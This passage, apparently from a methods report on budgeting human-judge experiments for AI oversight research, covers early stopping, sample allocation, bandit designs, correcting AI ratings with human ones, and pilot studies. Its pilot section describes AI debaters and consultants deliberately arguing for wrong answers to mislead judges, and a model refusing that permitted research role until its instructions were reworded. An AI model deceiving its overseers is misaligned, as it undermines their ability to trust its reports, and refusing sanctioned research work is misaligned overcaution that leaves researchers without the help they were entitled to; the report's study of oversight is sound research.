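The second study by Recchia and colleagues gives another reason to require strong evidence before stopping early. A two-look Pocock rule that allowed stopping for harm would have ended the study after the first wave, when the research guidance seemed to lower accuracy (p = 0.027). An O'Brien–Fleming rule would have required a p-value of about 0.01, so the study would have continued to the second wave. After that wave the difference was no longer significant, though the changes between waves may partly explain that.

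Neither rule in the table saves money when a procedure is useless, but researchers can add a futility rule, which ends a study that is unlikely to succeed. For example, they could stop the 662-judgment study halfway if the new procedure is doing no better than the old one. If the two are equally good, this rule stops the study half the time and saves an average of about 165 judgments, or $8,300 at $50 each. If the new procedure is really 10 points better, the rule stops the study only about 1% of the time. A harsher rule can make a study too likely to miss a real improvement. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that an unadjusted futility rule left power well below its 80% target.

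*Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a single early look at the data works best about halfway through a study under a Pocock-type rule and about two thirds of the way through under an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. This timing doesn't depend on the effect size, so researchers can choose it without knowing how well the procedure works.

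Early stopping also exaggerates results, because a study is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. *Chapter 11* simulates trials with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimate averaged 0.53 in the significant trials and 0.45 across all trials. Methods for correcting the estimate exist, but researchers rarely use them. Collecting the full sample may be better if the exact size of the benefit matters more than whether there is one.

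Stopping rules have saved much more in tests of AI models. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and reached equivalent overall conclusions. But the original plan tested each of 200 items ten times, and much of that repetition was unnecessary. Human studies are more often too small, so they have less to cut.

### Spending more where verdicts vary

If nearly every judge gets the easy questions right, a few judgments are enough to measure accuracy on them. Neyman allocation uses this fact to divide a sample between groups of questions. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the basic rule, which makes each group's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. When judgments in different groups cost different amounts, the rule becomes:

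n ∝ N × S / √c

Here n is the number of judgments to collect in a group, N is the number of questions in that group, S is the standard deviation of a single verdict, and c is the cost of one judgment. For right-or-wrong verdicts, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. The standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.49. If every judgment costs $10, the rule assigns 31% of the judgments to the easy questions and 69% to the hard ones. It then takes 871 judgments to measure overall accuracy as precisely as 1,000 judgments split evenly. The saving depends heavily on the costs:

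| Cost of an easy judgment | Cost of a hard judgment | Best split, easy to hard | Saving compared with an even split |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $10 | 31 to 69 | 13% |
| $5 | $20 | 47 to 53 | Less than 1% |
| $20 | $5 | 18 to 82 | 40% |

The second row is probably the most common case in oversight experiments, since hard questions usually take longer. Verdicts on hard questions vary more but also cost more, and these two effects nearly cancel out. The third row could apply if the easy questions came with long documents. The saving also depends on one group being very easy. If accuracy were 80% on one half and 60% on the other, with equal costs, the rule would save only 1%.

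The researchers then have to weight each group by its share of the questions, not its share of the judgments. In the first row, overall accuracy is 77.5%, but a plain average of the verdicts would give about 71% because most verdicts are on hard questions. To compare two procedures, researchers can add the variances under both to find S for each group, then divide the judgments among the groups in the same way for both procedures.

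Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a two-stage method for checking AI outputs. Researchers collect ten judgments from each group, estimate how much they vary, and use the estimates to divide the remaining budget. Before calculating each group's standard deviation, they add half a correct answer and half an incorrect one. Without this adjustment, a group with ten correct answers out of ten would seem to have no variation and would receive no further judgments.

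Ten judgments are still very few. A group with 80% accuracy has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. The adjusted estimate of S would then be 0.21 instead of its true value of 0.40, so the group would get about half the weight it should. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that errors like this can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

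Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of allocation on real human judgments in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took 19 AI systems that answer questions and cite evidence, each with 1,000 answers that people had already checked. They then measured how closely different ways of choosing only 250 human labels per system reproduced the result from the full set.

One rule assigned more labels to groups of answers where an AI judge's scores predicted more variability. It gave better estimates than proportional sampling for 13 of the 19 systems, but its effect on the average squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one case where it did worse, the scores predicted almost no variability in the highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's sample from 25 labels to five, even though people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

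For all 19 systems, using 50 of the 250 labels on a pilot to learn the variability did worse than relying on the AI scores. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based allocations did better than the scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Averaging helped in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which is also sensible for an oversight experiment, unless earlier data show that one large group of questions is very easy.

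### Sending judges to the better procedure

Bandit methods assign more judges to the conditions that have done best so far. A common version, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each condition. For each new judge, it draws a random value from each condition's range and assigns the judge to the condition with the highest value. At first the ranges overlap, so the assignments are fairly even. As the results begin to favor one condition, it gets most of the new judges.

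Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, used Thompson sampling in three university courses, where instructors wanted more students to see the better explanations. Judges in an oversight experiment don't benefit from using the better procedure, so there is less reason to accept the statistical drawbacks of Thompson sampling.

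In simulations with two equally good conditions, Williams and colleagues found that Thompson sampling raised the false positive rate from 5% to as much as 13%. If one condition does poorly at first by chance, it gets few new participants, so its average stays too low. The other condition gets enough participants for its average to settle near its true value, so the two conditions appear to differ even though they are equally good.

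When the true success rates were 45% and 55%, power fell from 80% to 56% because adaptive assignment left too few participants in the worse condition. Splitting 400 judgments 320 to 80 compares two conditions only about as precisely as splitting 256 evenly. One corrected test brought the false positive rate back to 5% but reduced power to 17%. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) proposes a compromise in which some participants are still assigned with equal probability.

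Bandit methods make more sense when researchers have many interfaces or prompts and need only the best one. With eight versions and 800 judgments, an even split gives each version 100. Researchers could instead test all eight with 33 judgments each, keep the best four for another 67 each, and give the last two another 134 each. The two finalists then have 234 judgments each, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.7 points, compared with about 5.6 for an even split. The risk is dropping a good version early. A version with 85% accuracy, competing against seven with 75%, would fail to reach the second round about 8% of the time.

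Khan and colleagues could have used a method like this in their seven preliminary experiments. If dropping weak versions early had cut the number of judgments by a quarter, it would have saved about $3,200.

The best recent evidence comes from machine translation. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 37 contests from 2023 to 2025, with an average of 15 translation systems each. They scored every system on five items, then chose which system to test next with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank, so the leader was twice as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. Averaged across a range of budgets, this raised agreement with the full ranking from 0.924 to 0.951, on a measure that gives extra weight to the top places and where 1 is perfect.

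This is a better ranking for the same money, but Zouhar and colleagues don't convert it into a percentage saving. They report that the 2026 contest, WMT26, used dynamic sampling with live human evaluation. WMT26's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) presented the plan as a way for people to evaluate nearly every system, instead of dropping the weaker ones based on automatic scores. Neither source gives a measured saving from the live contest.

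Allocating labels to measure each system more accurately may not be the best way to identify the top system. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, allocating labels by predicted variability improved the estimates for most systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

Researchers should test the winning version again with new judgments, whatever method they used to choose it. If eight versions all have a true accuracy of 75% and each gets 100 judgments, the highest score will average about 81%. Comparing the winner with the old procedure on new judgments, with judges assigned evenly between the two, removes this exaggeration.

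### A second judgment or a new question?

If researchers want to know how accurate judges are on average, it is usually better to pay for a judgment on a new question than for a second judgment on an old one. A second judgment helps if they need a reliable verdict on that particular question, for example to build an answer key.

Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on average, but some questions mislead most of them, so that verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. With about 300 judgments, the researchers could choose any of these designs:

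| Questions | Judgments per question | Majority verdict correct | Equivalent number of independent judgments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 75% | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 80% | 214 |
| 60 | 5 | 82% | 167 |
| 43 | 7 | 83% | 137 |

The majority column assumes one plausible pattern of question difficulty (a beta distribution). Going from one judgment per question to three makes the verdict noticeably more reliable, but going from three to seven adds only 3 points. Even with unlimited judges, the majority would be right on only 87.5% of questions, because most judges get the rest wrong. The estimate of average accuracy gets steadily less precise as the number of judgments per question increases.

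Researchers who want a reliable verdict can save money by asking for a third judgment only when the first two disagree. The majority verdict is the same as if they had always asked three people. If the first two disagree 30% of the time, each question needs an average of 2.3 judgments instead of three, a saving of 23%.

Studies of human labels also show diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label helped to predict the other labels on the same item. In all three of its datasets, the second extra label helped less than half as much as the first. In simulations, spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. For image annotation, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement improved steeply with the first few raters but much more slowly beyond six to eight.

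Whether to pay for more items or more ratings per item also depends on how researchers score the results. In simulations comparing two AI models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items helped most when the measure was how often one model beat the other, while more ratings per item helped most when it was the average distance from the human ratings. An oversight experiment that counts correct verdicts against an answer key is closer to the first case, so money is usually better spent on new questions, unless they are expensive to write.

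### Batches, drift and a rule set in advance

Early stopping saves less when judgments keep arriving after the researchers have decided to look at the results. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) allows for 75 people who have enrolled but don't yet have results at the look. If 75 extra judgments were under way at each early look in the O'Brien–Fleming example, the average saving would fall from 133 judgments to about 89. Researchers can pause recruitment on an online platform while they run the analysis, but pausing is harder with freelancers who have each agreed to answer 48 long questions.

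Looks should also come after complete batches, with both procedures and all question types in the planned proportions. If the easy questions come first, an early result may not apply to the rest. When judges answer many questions each, the analysis at each look has to account for clustering, as the final one does.

Changes in judges' skill can badly bias the results of a bandit method. Suppose two procedures are equally good, and practice raises judges' accuracy from 70% in the first half of a study to 80% in the second. The researchers split the first 200 judgments evenly, then assign 160 of the next 200 to the procedure that happens to be ahead. That procedure's overall accuracy will be about 76%, compared with 73% for the other. Comparing the procedures within each half removes this false gap. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that people who see mostly good translations may become stricter.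 Judges who see mostly convincing debates may likewise change how much they trust debaters.

*Don't Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* (2021) points out that staff who see early results may also behave differently afterwards, and recommends keeping them blind to those results. This matters especially in live debates. Research team members took part in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, and they might have argued or judged differently if they had known that debate was ahead in the early results. An independent analyst or an automated script can run the test and tell the team only whether to continue.

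Before collecting any data, the team should write down when it will check the results, what result will make it stop, the maximum sample size and how it will analyse the data. In the O'Brien–Fleming example, the team could plan to test after 224 and 448 judgments, stop for a benefit only if p is below 0.0005 at the first test or 0.014 at the second, and otherwise continue to 673. The budget has to cover all 673 judgments, because the study has about a 41% chance of needing them all even if the procedure is as good as the team hopes.

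## Can AI ratings replace some of the human ones?

AI ratings can replace some human ratings, and occasionally most of them, if the AI closely predicts what people would say about each item. They are likely to save much less in a study of how well people judge, because the AI then has to predict people's mistakes.

### Using people to correct the AI

In two-stage sampling, an AI rates every item, people rate a random part of them, and researchers use the human ratings to correct the AI's average. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes this as an alternative to a common practice: comparing an AI with people on a few items, then discarding the human ratings and relying on the AI if the two agree often enough. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

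estimate = average AI rating of all items + average of (human rating − AI rating) on the items people reviewed

Suppose an AI rates 1,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. People review a random 100 of the 1,000 and accept 74, while the AI accepted 82 of the same 100. The AI's acceptance rate was 8 points too high on this sample, so we subtract 8 from 80 and estimate that people would accept 72% of all the answers. The human ratings alone would have given 74%. The estimate is 2 points lower because the AI accepted 82% of the sample but only 80% of the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly better than the rest.

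The estimate stays valid even if the AI is useless. If the AI accepted every answer, its average would be 100%, the correction would be −26 points, and the estimate would be 74%, the same as without the AI. The correction works because people review a random sample, so the AI's average error in that sample differs only by chance from its average error on all the items.

People can review some kinds of items more often than others, as long as the researchers know each item's chance of review. If people review half of the doubtful answers and a tenth of the others, each correction counts twice in the first group and ten times in the second. But if reviewers choose their own items or skip the hard ones, nobody knows those chances, and the overall correction can be wrong.

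Machine-learning researchers call a closely related method prediction-powered inference (PPI). In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that PPI's basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

The simple formula can give a less precise estimate than human ratings alone. Suppose people and the AI each accept 75% of answers and agree on 80% of them. The differences between their ratings vary slightly more than the human ratings, so the AI adds noise. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying every AI rating by a weight, which would be about 0.47 in this example. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen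 one makes it at least as precise as human ratings alone.

### How many human ratings are still necessary?

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. It equals the square of the correlation between them. If a study would need n* human ratings without AI, Kim's variance formula implies that with N AI ratings it needs:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

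In Kim's main example, the researchers need the precision of 200 human ratings, and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings, they need 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or 65 human ratings. However many AI ratings they add, they still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60 human ratings. The next table applies the formula to other values of R².

| R² | Human ratings with 400 AI ratings | With 2,000 AI ratings | With unlimited AI ratings |
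|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

At $50 per human rating, using 65 instead of 200 saves $6,750, and 2,000 AI ratings at a cent each cost only $20. But the researchers also need 2,000 items to rate. Going from 400 items to 2,000 saves 28 human ratings, or $1,400, so it saves money only if the 1,600 extra items cost less than about 88 cents each. Generating one AI debate costs $0.50 to $2.40, by the earlier estimates.

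Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, reach the same rule of thumb that an R² of 0.5 saves about half the human ratings. In their simulations, adding more AI ratings helped little beyond 10 to 20 per human rating. They also found the formulas unreliable with fewer than about 20 human ratings.

The last row of the table comes close to that limit. If people and the AI each accept 75% of answers, an R² of 0.9 means they disagree on about 2% of them. A random sample of 22 answers would then contain no disagreements about 65% of the time. In those samples, the correction and its apparent uncertainty would both be zero, even though the AI does make mistakes.

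### Reviewing more where the AI predicts poorly

An AI may predict human ratings well on some kinds of items and badly on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human ratings are more useful where the AI predicts poorly, so Neyman allocation applies here too, with the AI's errors in place of the ratings.

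In one of Kim's examples, the AI rates two kinds of items, 500 with an R² of 0.8 and 500 with an R² of 0.3. To match 200 human ratings, people need to review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. If every item had the same chance of review, they would need to review about 102, so reviewing more of the second kind saves around 8%. The largest saving in the paper was 12.9%, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

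*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that goes further, choosing which AI models should rate each item as well as how likely a person is to review it. That could help if some models cost much more than others. For most oversight studies, the extra planning is hard to justify for a gain of a few percent.

### Why high agreement can save so little

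If people accept 75% of answers, an AI that accepts every answer agrees with them 75% of the time, but its R² is zero. Agreement has to be very high before AI ratings can replace many human ones. The table again assumes that people and the AI each accept 75% of answers, and that the study would need 200 human ratings without AI.

| Agreement between people and AI | R² | Fewest human ratings |
|---:|---:|---:|
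| 80% | 0.22 | 157 |
| 85% | 0.36 | 128 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 93 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 50 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting its ratings can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings occurred only when the best models at the time judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for oversight research, which is mostly about the strongest models, because no stronger model exists to judge them.

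AI ratings save fewer human labels when the outcome is rare. In one example from Chen and colleagues, researchers wanted to estimate the share of skin images that showed melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best model could tell melanoma from other images fairly well, but it reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. Anyone measuring a rare failure of an AI system should expect a similarly small saving.

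The share of human ratings that an AI judge can replace also depends on the type of rater. Squaring the correlations that Narayanan found for summary ratings gives an R² of about 0.30 for experts and almost zero for crowdworkers, so the same AI judge could have replaced up to 30% of the expert ratings and almost none of the crowdworkers'.

### Comparing two procedures

Researchers comparing two procedures need a separate correction for each. Suppose an AI predicts how often judges will be right, and its predictions are 5 points too high for debate and 5 points too low for consultancy. A single correction based on all the human ratings would be about zero, so debate would look 10 points better relative to consultancy than it is. Mozer shows that collecting more human ratings doesn't reduce this bias, but using separate corrections removes it.

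The bias is plausible because a new procedure can change the features an AI relies on. Debates are usually longer than consultancies and contain more quotations, which might raise an AI's ratings more than people's. Mozer also warns that companies update their models without notice. If one version rates the items that people review and a later version rates the rest, the correction may not apply to the second group, so researchers should rate everything with one fixed version.

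If both procedures use the same questions, the saving depends on how well the AI predicts the difference between each pair of verdicts. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI can be much better or worse at predicting this difference than at predicting the verdicts themselves. It might predict which questions are hard, which pairing already accounts for, but not which ones debate will help with.

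### Giving people the doubtful cases

Two-stage sampling corrects the average rating but not the individual ratings. Researchers who need a reliable rating for every item, perhaps to build an answer key, can have people rate the items on which the AI is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

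Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and tried to rate each sentence 50 times. The researchers used its most common verdict as its rating, and the share of valid attempts that gave this verdict as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's rating with the majority verdict of people recruited through Prolific.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
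| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating its doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The 280 doubtful cases made up 15% of the total. People were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, so using the human ratings for these cases gave a net gain of about 30 correct answers. The improvement over the AI alone was significant (p = 0.012), but it may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

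They also tested which kinds of AI help made people more accurate on the doubtful cases. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it produced no significant overall gain. A simple debate, with one AI argument for each verdict, didn't help either, but the model had no training in arguing both sides, and people had to read about twice as much text as with any other form of help.

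In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A team that relies on an early test of AI help could end up paying for help that makes its experienced raters less accurate.

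If people review only the doubtful cases, they will also miss the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 8% of the other 1,638 sentences, or around 125. Researchers could instead have people review all 280 doubtful sentences and a random tenth of the rest, for a total of 444 reviews. This would improve the individual ratings, and counting each correction in the second group ten times would give a valid estimate of overall accuracy.

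### Specialists who only rule answers out

For some questions, no single expert knows the whole answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

Each question has several possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules one option out. If there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one on a share q of the questions that got a "no", its estimated accuracy is:

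accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, because the specialist was chosen at random. Its error rate is therefore about three times the rate at which it picks that option. If it picks the ruled-out option on 8% of questions, it is wrong on about 24% and right on about 76%.

A "no" provides less information than a full answer. To match one ordinary label, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. With four options and 75% accuracy, that is about 3.7, so this saves money only if a specialist can rule out an option for less than about 27% of the cost of finding the correct one. In one dataset that Yin and colleagues used, the task is to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report comes from. The AI was right only about 20% of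 the time, so one ordinary label was worth about 71 "no" answers.

In these experiments, Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' answers from existing answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real specialists can rule out options reliably. With four options, the formula would count three AI errors each time a specialist wrongly ruled out a correct answer that the AI had chosen. The method also adds nothing to a debate between two answers, because ruling out one identifies the other as correct. It would be more useful for a study of medical diagnosis with many options, where the formula could score the judges' answers in the same way as the AI's.

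### Can an AI predict people's mistakes?

All of the methods that combine AI and human ratings estimate what the human ratings would be, so they are useful only if human ratings are accurate. Kim assumes that the human ratings are the gold standard. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake.

To replace human ratings in an oversight experiment, an AI has to predict which debates will mislead people. Even an AI that can answer every question is no help if it predicts that every judge will be right. Researchers have to show that the AI can predict judges' mistakes before they rely on it.

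The closest evidence comes from attempts to simulate participants in surveys and psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 AI predictions. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, which implies an R² of only about 0.12 between the AI predictions and the human decisions. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

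Using the predictions without human data would be much riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which AI models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If the same happened in oversight experiments, almost any new procedure would look helpful. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, also concludes that simulated participants can add to human ones but not fully replace them.

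More capable models may predict people's verdicts better, but people's inconsistency limits how accurate those predictions can be. If two judges' verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.2, only 20% of the variation comes from the question and the debate, and the rest comes from differences between judges and from chance. An AI that sees only the debate therefore can't have an R² above 0.2. Even at that limit, detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% would take about 870 independent judgments per condition instead of 1,090.

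To find out how close an AI comes, researchers could give it debates that people have already judged, ask it how likely each judge was to be right, and compare its predictions with the verdicts. They would have to do this for every procedure in the study, because an AI that predicts mistakes in consultancies may not predict them in debates. Hullman and colleagues also caution that by the time researchers have enough human data to measure the AI's errors well, they may have enough that they don't need the AI.

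AI ratings look more promising for making answer keys cheaper. Suppose 300 judges each answer a different question with two options, and 75% of them are right. A full expert key would cost $45,000 at $150 per question. If an AI drafts the key and gets 95% of the answers right, experts could check a random 100 questions for $15,000. The researchers would score all the judges against the draft, then use the checked questions to correct the measured accuracy. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the judges', the result would be about as precise as one from 200 judges scored against a full expert key.

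Mistakes in the answer key might well be related to the judges' mistakes. If the same model drafts the key and advises the judges, the judges it misleads will match its wrong answers and look more accurate than they are. Correcting each procedure separately removes this bias but leaves a less precise result. A different model should therefore draft the key.

### When the AI predicts worse than expected

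Researchers have to estimate R² before they know how many human ratings to buy, usually from a pilot. If the pilot overstates R², they will buy too few. Suppose they plan for an R² of 0.7 and collect 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings, expecting the precision of 200 human ratings. If R² is actually 0.5, they get the precision of 126 human ratings, and power falls from a planned 80% to about 60%. If it is 0.3, they get the precision of 92, and power falls to about 47%.

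The estimate remains unbiased, and a confidence interval calculated from the main study's data will be wider to reflect the AI's poorer predictions. The researchers are more likely to miss a real effect but no more likely to find one that doesn't exist.

Small pilots can easily be this far off. If people and the AI both rate 30 items and the true R² is 0.5, the estimate could fall between about 0.2 and 0.7. The estimate will also be too high if the researchers adjusted the AI's instructions until it matched people on those same items, or if the pilot items were easier to predict than the rest.

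Kim recommends planning for a conservatively low R², or checking how the design performs across a range of plausible values. If the pilot estimate is 0.7, planning for 0.5 raises the number of human ratings from 65 to 106. At $50 each, the extra 41 cost $2,050, and the study still needs only about half as many human ratings as it would without AI.

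## What can a pilot settle, and what can it not?

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study. It can show that a design doesn't work, and it can provide many of the figures a budget needs, such as the minutes per judgment. It collects far too few judgments to show how much a procedure improves accuracy.

### A study that stopped after 40 judgments

Researchers at New York University (NYU) wanted to test debate using a real gap in skill, rather than by hiding a story from the judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people without programming experience judged questions about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the correct output. AI models served as the debaters and consultants, and judges could search the web.

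One of the functions looked like it converted numbers to another base, but it subtracted the base at each step instead of dividing by it. For 8 and base 3, the correct answer was therefore 222, while ordinary conversion gives 22. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on this question.

In each pilot, everyone judged two debates and two consultancies. They had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they needed little training.

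| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source of questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS (harder) |
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, honest consultant | 84% | 66% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, dishonest consultant | 80% | 88% |

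The researchers needed dishonest consultants to fool the judges fairly often, as a more capable AI system might. The published averages imply that only seven of the 20 consultants argued for a wrong answer, and none of them succeeded. Human consultants had deceived Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time. At that rate, all seven would fail about 3% of the time.

The transcripts show why the judges did so well. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and one debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. When a judge pressed a consultant for evidence, the consultant cited the function's "abstract evaluative condition". The researchers therefore switched to harder questions and a different model. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of the program running, with a falsified version for the dishonest side.

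This created new problems. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. On easy questions, it often refused anyway or argued for the correct answer. On harder questions, it refused less, but the honest side also made more mistakes. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. The judges made little use of the search tool, although a web search should be a good defence against a model that invents programming rules.

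The researchers dropped the project in that form. They don't regard it as a negative result for debate, because judges did so well in consultancy that the experiment hadn't created the problem debate is supposed to solve. That reading is fair, and debate also had almost no room to improve on consultancy, where judges were right 19 times out of 20.

The post doesn't give the cost, but the 40 judgments would have cost about $700 if each session took half an hour at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. A main study able to detect an improvement from 75% to 85% would have needed about 500 judgments, which would cost $8,750 on the same assumptions. The pilots also prevented a misleading result. A large study of the same design might have found that debate was no better than consultancy, and readers could easily have blamed debate.

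Researchers can find some of these problems before they pay any judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers later debates with AI judges, reports that many datasets were unsuitable. The models had mastered HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and too many of the labels in APPS were wrong. Wrong labels would have mattered less in the NYU pilots, because anyone can check what a function returns by running it.

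### Setting the rules

Michael and colleagues ran their first pilot on themselves, so they needed no outside judges. They tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point well enough, so they repeated old arguments. Judges were left with basic confusions. Honest debaters tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. In the final version, the judge comments after every round and decides when to end the debate.

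The pilot also settled the order of speeches. The debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so that neither can frame the question first and the dishonest debater can't build a story around the honest one's argument. They then take turns, which makes the debate easier to follow. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 of quotation. Debaters didn't always fill longer speeches, and shorter ones sometimes left too little room for a complete argument.

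The penalty for extra rounds worked less well. Judges lost 0.05 points for each extra round, which was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if another round raised that to 92%. But judges in the main study often stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suggest this was because another round took time and effort, which they hadn't accounted for. Researchers judging their own experiment may be more patient than other people, so at least one pilot should use the kind of judges the main study will hire.

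Parrish and colleagues used times measured in a pilot to set the time limit for their two-turn experiment. Three quarters of the better judges' first verdicts, based on the arguments alone, took 101 seconds or less. Three quarters of their verdicts with the story took 195 seconds or less. The two times add up to just under five minutes, so they made five minutes the limit for each judgment.

Parrish and colleagues also paid judges $5 each to answer a survey about the task, and 28 replied, for a total of $140. Several said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. Accuracy scores alone wouldn't have shown this. The researchers then changed the bonuses and told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task.

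### Choosing the best judges

Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, hired 32 people for the pilot and kept the 16 who did best. Selecting judges this way makes the main study less noisy, but its results then describe people chosen for doing well in the pilot.

Some of the judges who do best in a pilot are lucky. Suppose judges' true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each judge answers 20 pilot questions. Luck then causes about as much variation in their scores as skill does. The top-scoring half would average around 81% in the pilot, but their true accuracy would average only about 76%. Researchers who used the 81% to plan the main study would underestimate the room for improvement.

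The test used to select judges can also affect the results. Parrish and colleagues ranked judges by how accurately they answered after looking at the story, which favours people who are good at finding answers in a text. These people may need written arguments less than others do. The comparison between conditions was still fair, because the same judges worked with and without arguments, but a less strictly selected group might have benefited more from the arguments or been misled by them more often.

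Selecting judges is reasonable if developers would select them the same way when using the procedure. The cost of screening out the other candidates is then part of the procedure's price as well as the experiment's budget. If the aim is to learn whether ordinary people can supervise an AI system, researchers should exclude only judges who don't follow the instructions.

### What to measure for the budget

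*What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research* (Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026) lists quantities that a pilot can help estimate, including variance, missing data and the similarity of scores within a group. The next table shows how precisely a fairly large pilot would estimate the ones that matter most for an oversight budget. It assumes 20 judges with ten judgments each, half of them in the comparison condition.

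| Quantity | Pilot result | Plausible range (95%) | Consequence for the budget |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Minutes per judgment | 10 | 8 to 12 | Pay per judgment could be about 20% higher or lower |
| Judges who drop out or fail the checks | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% | Each usable judgment costs 5% to 56% more, if all are paid |
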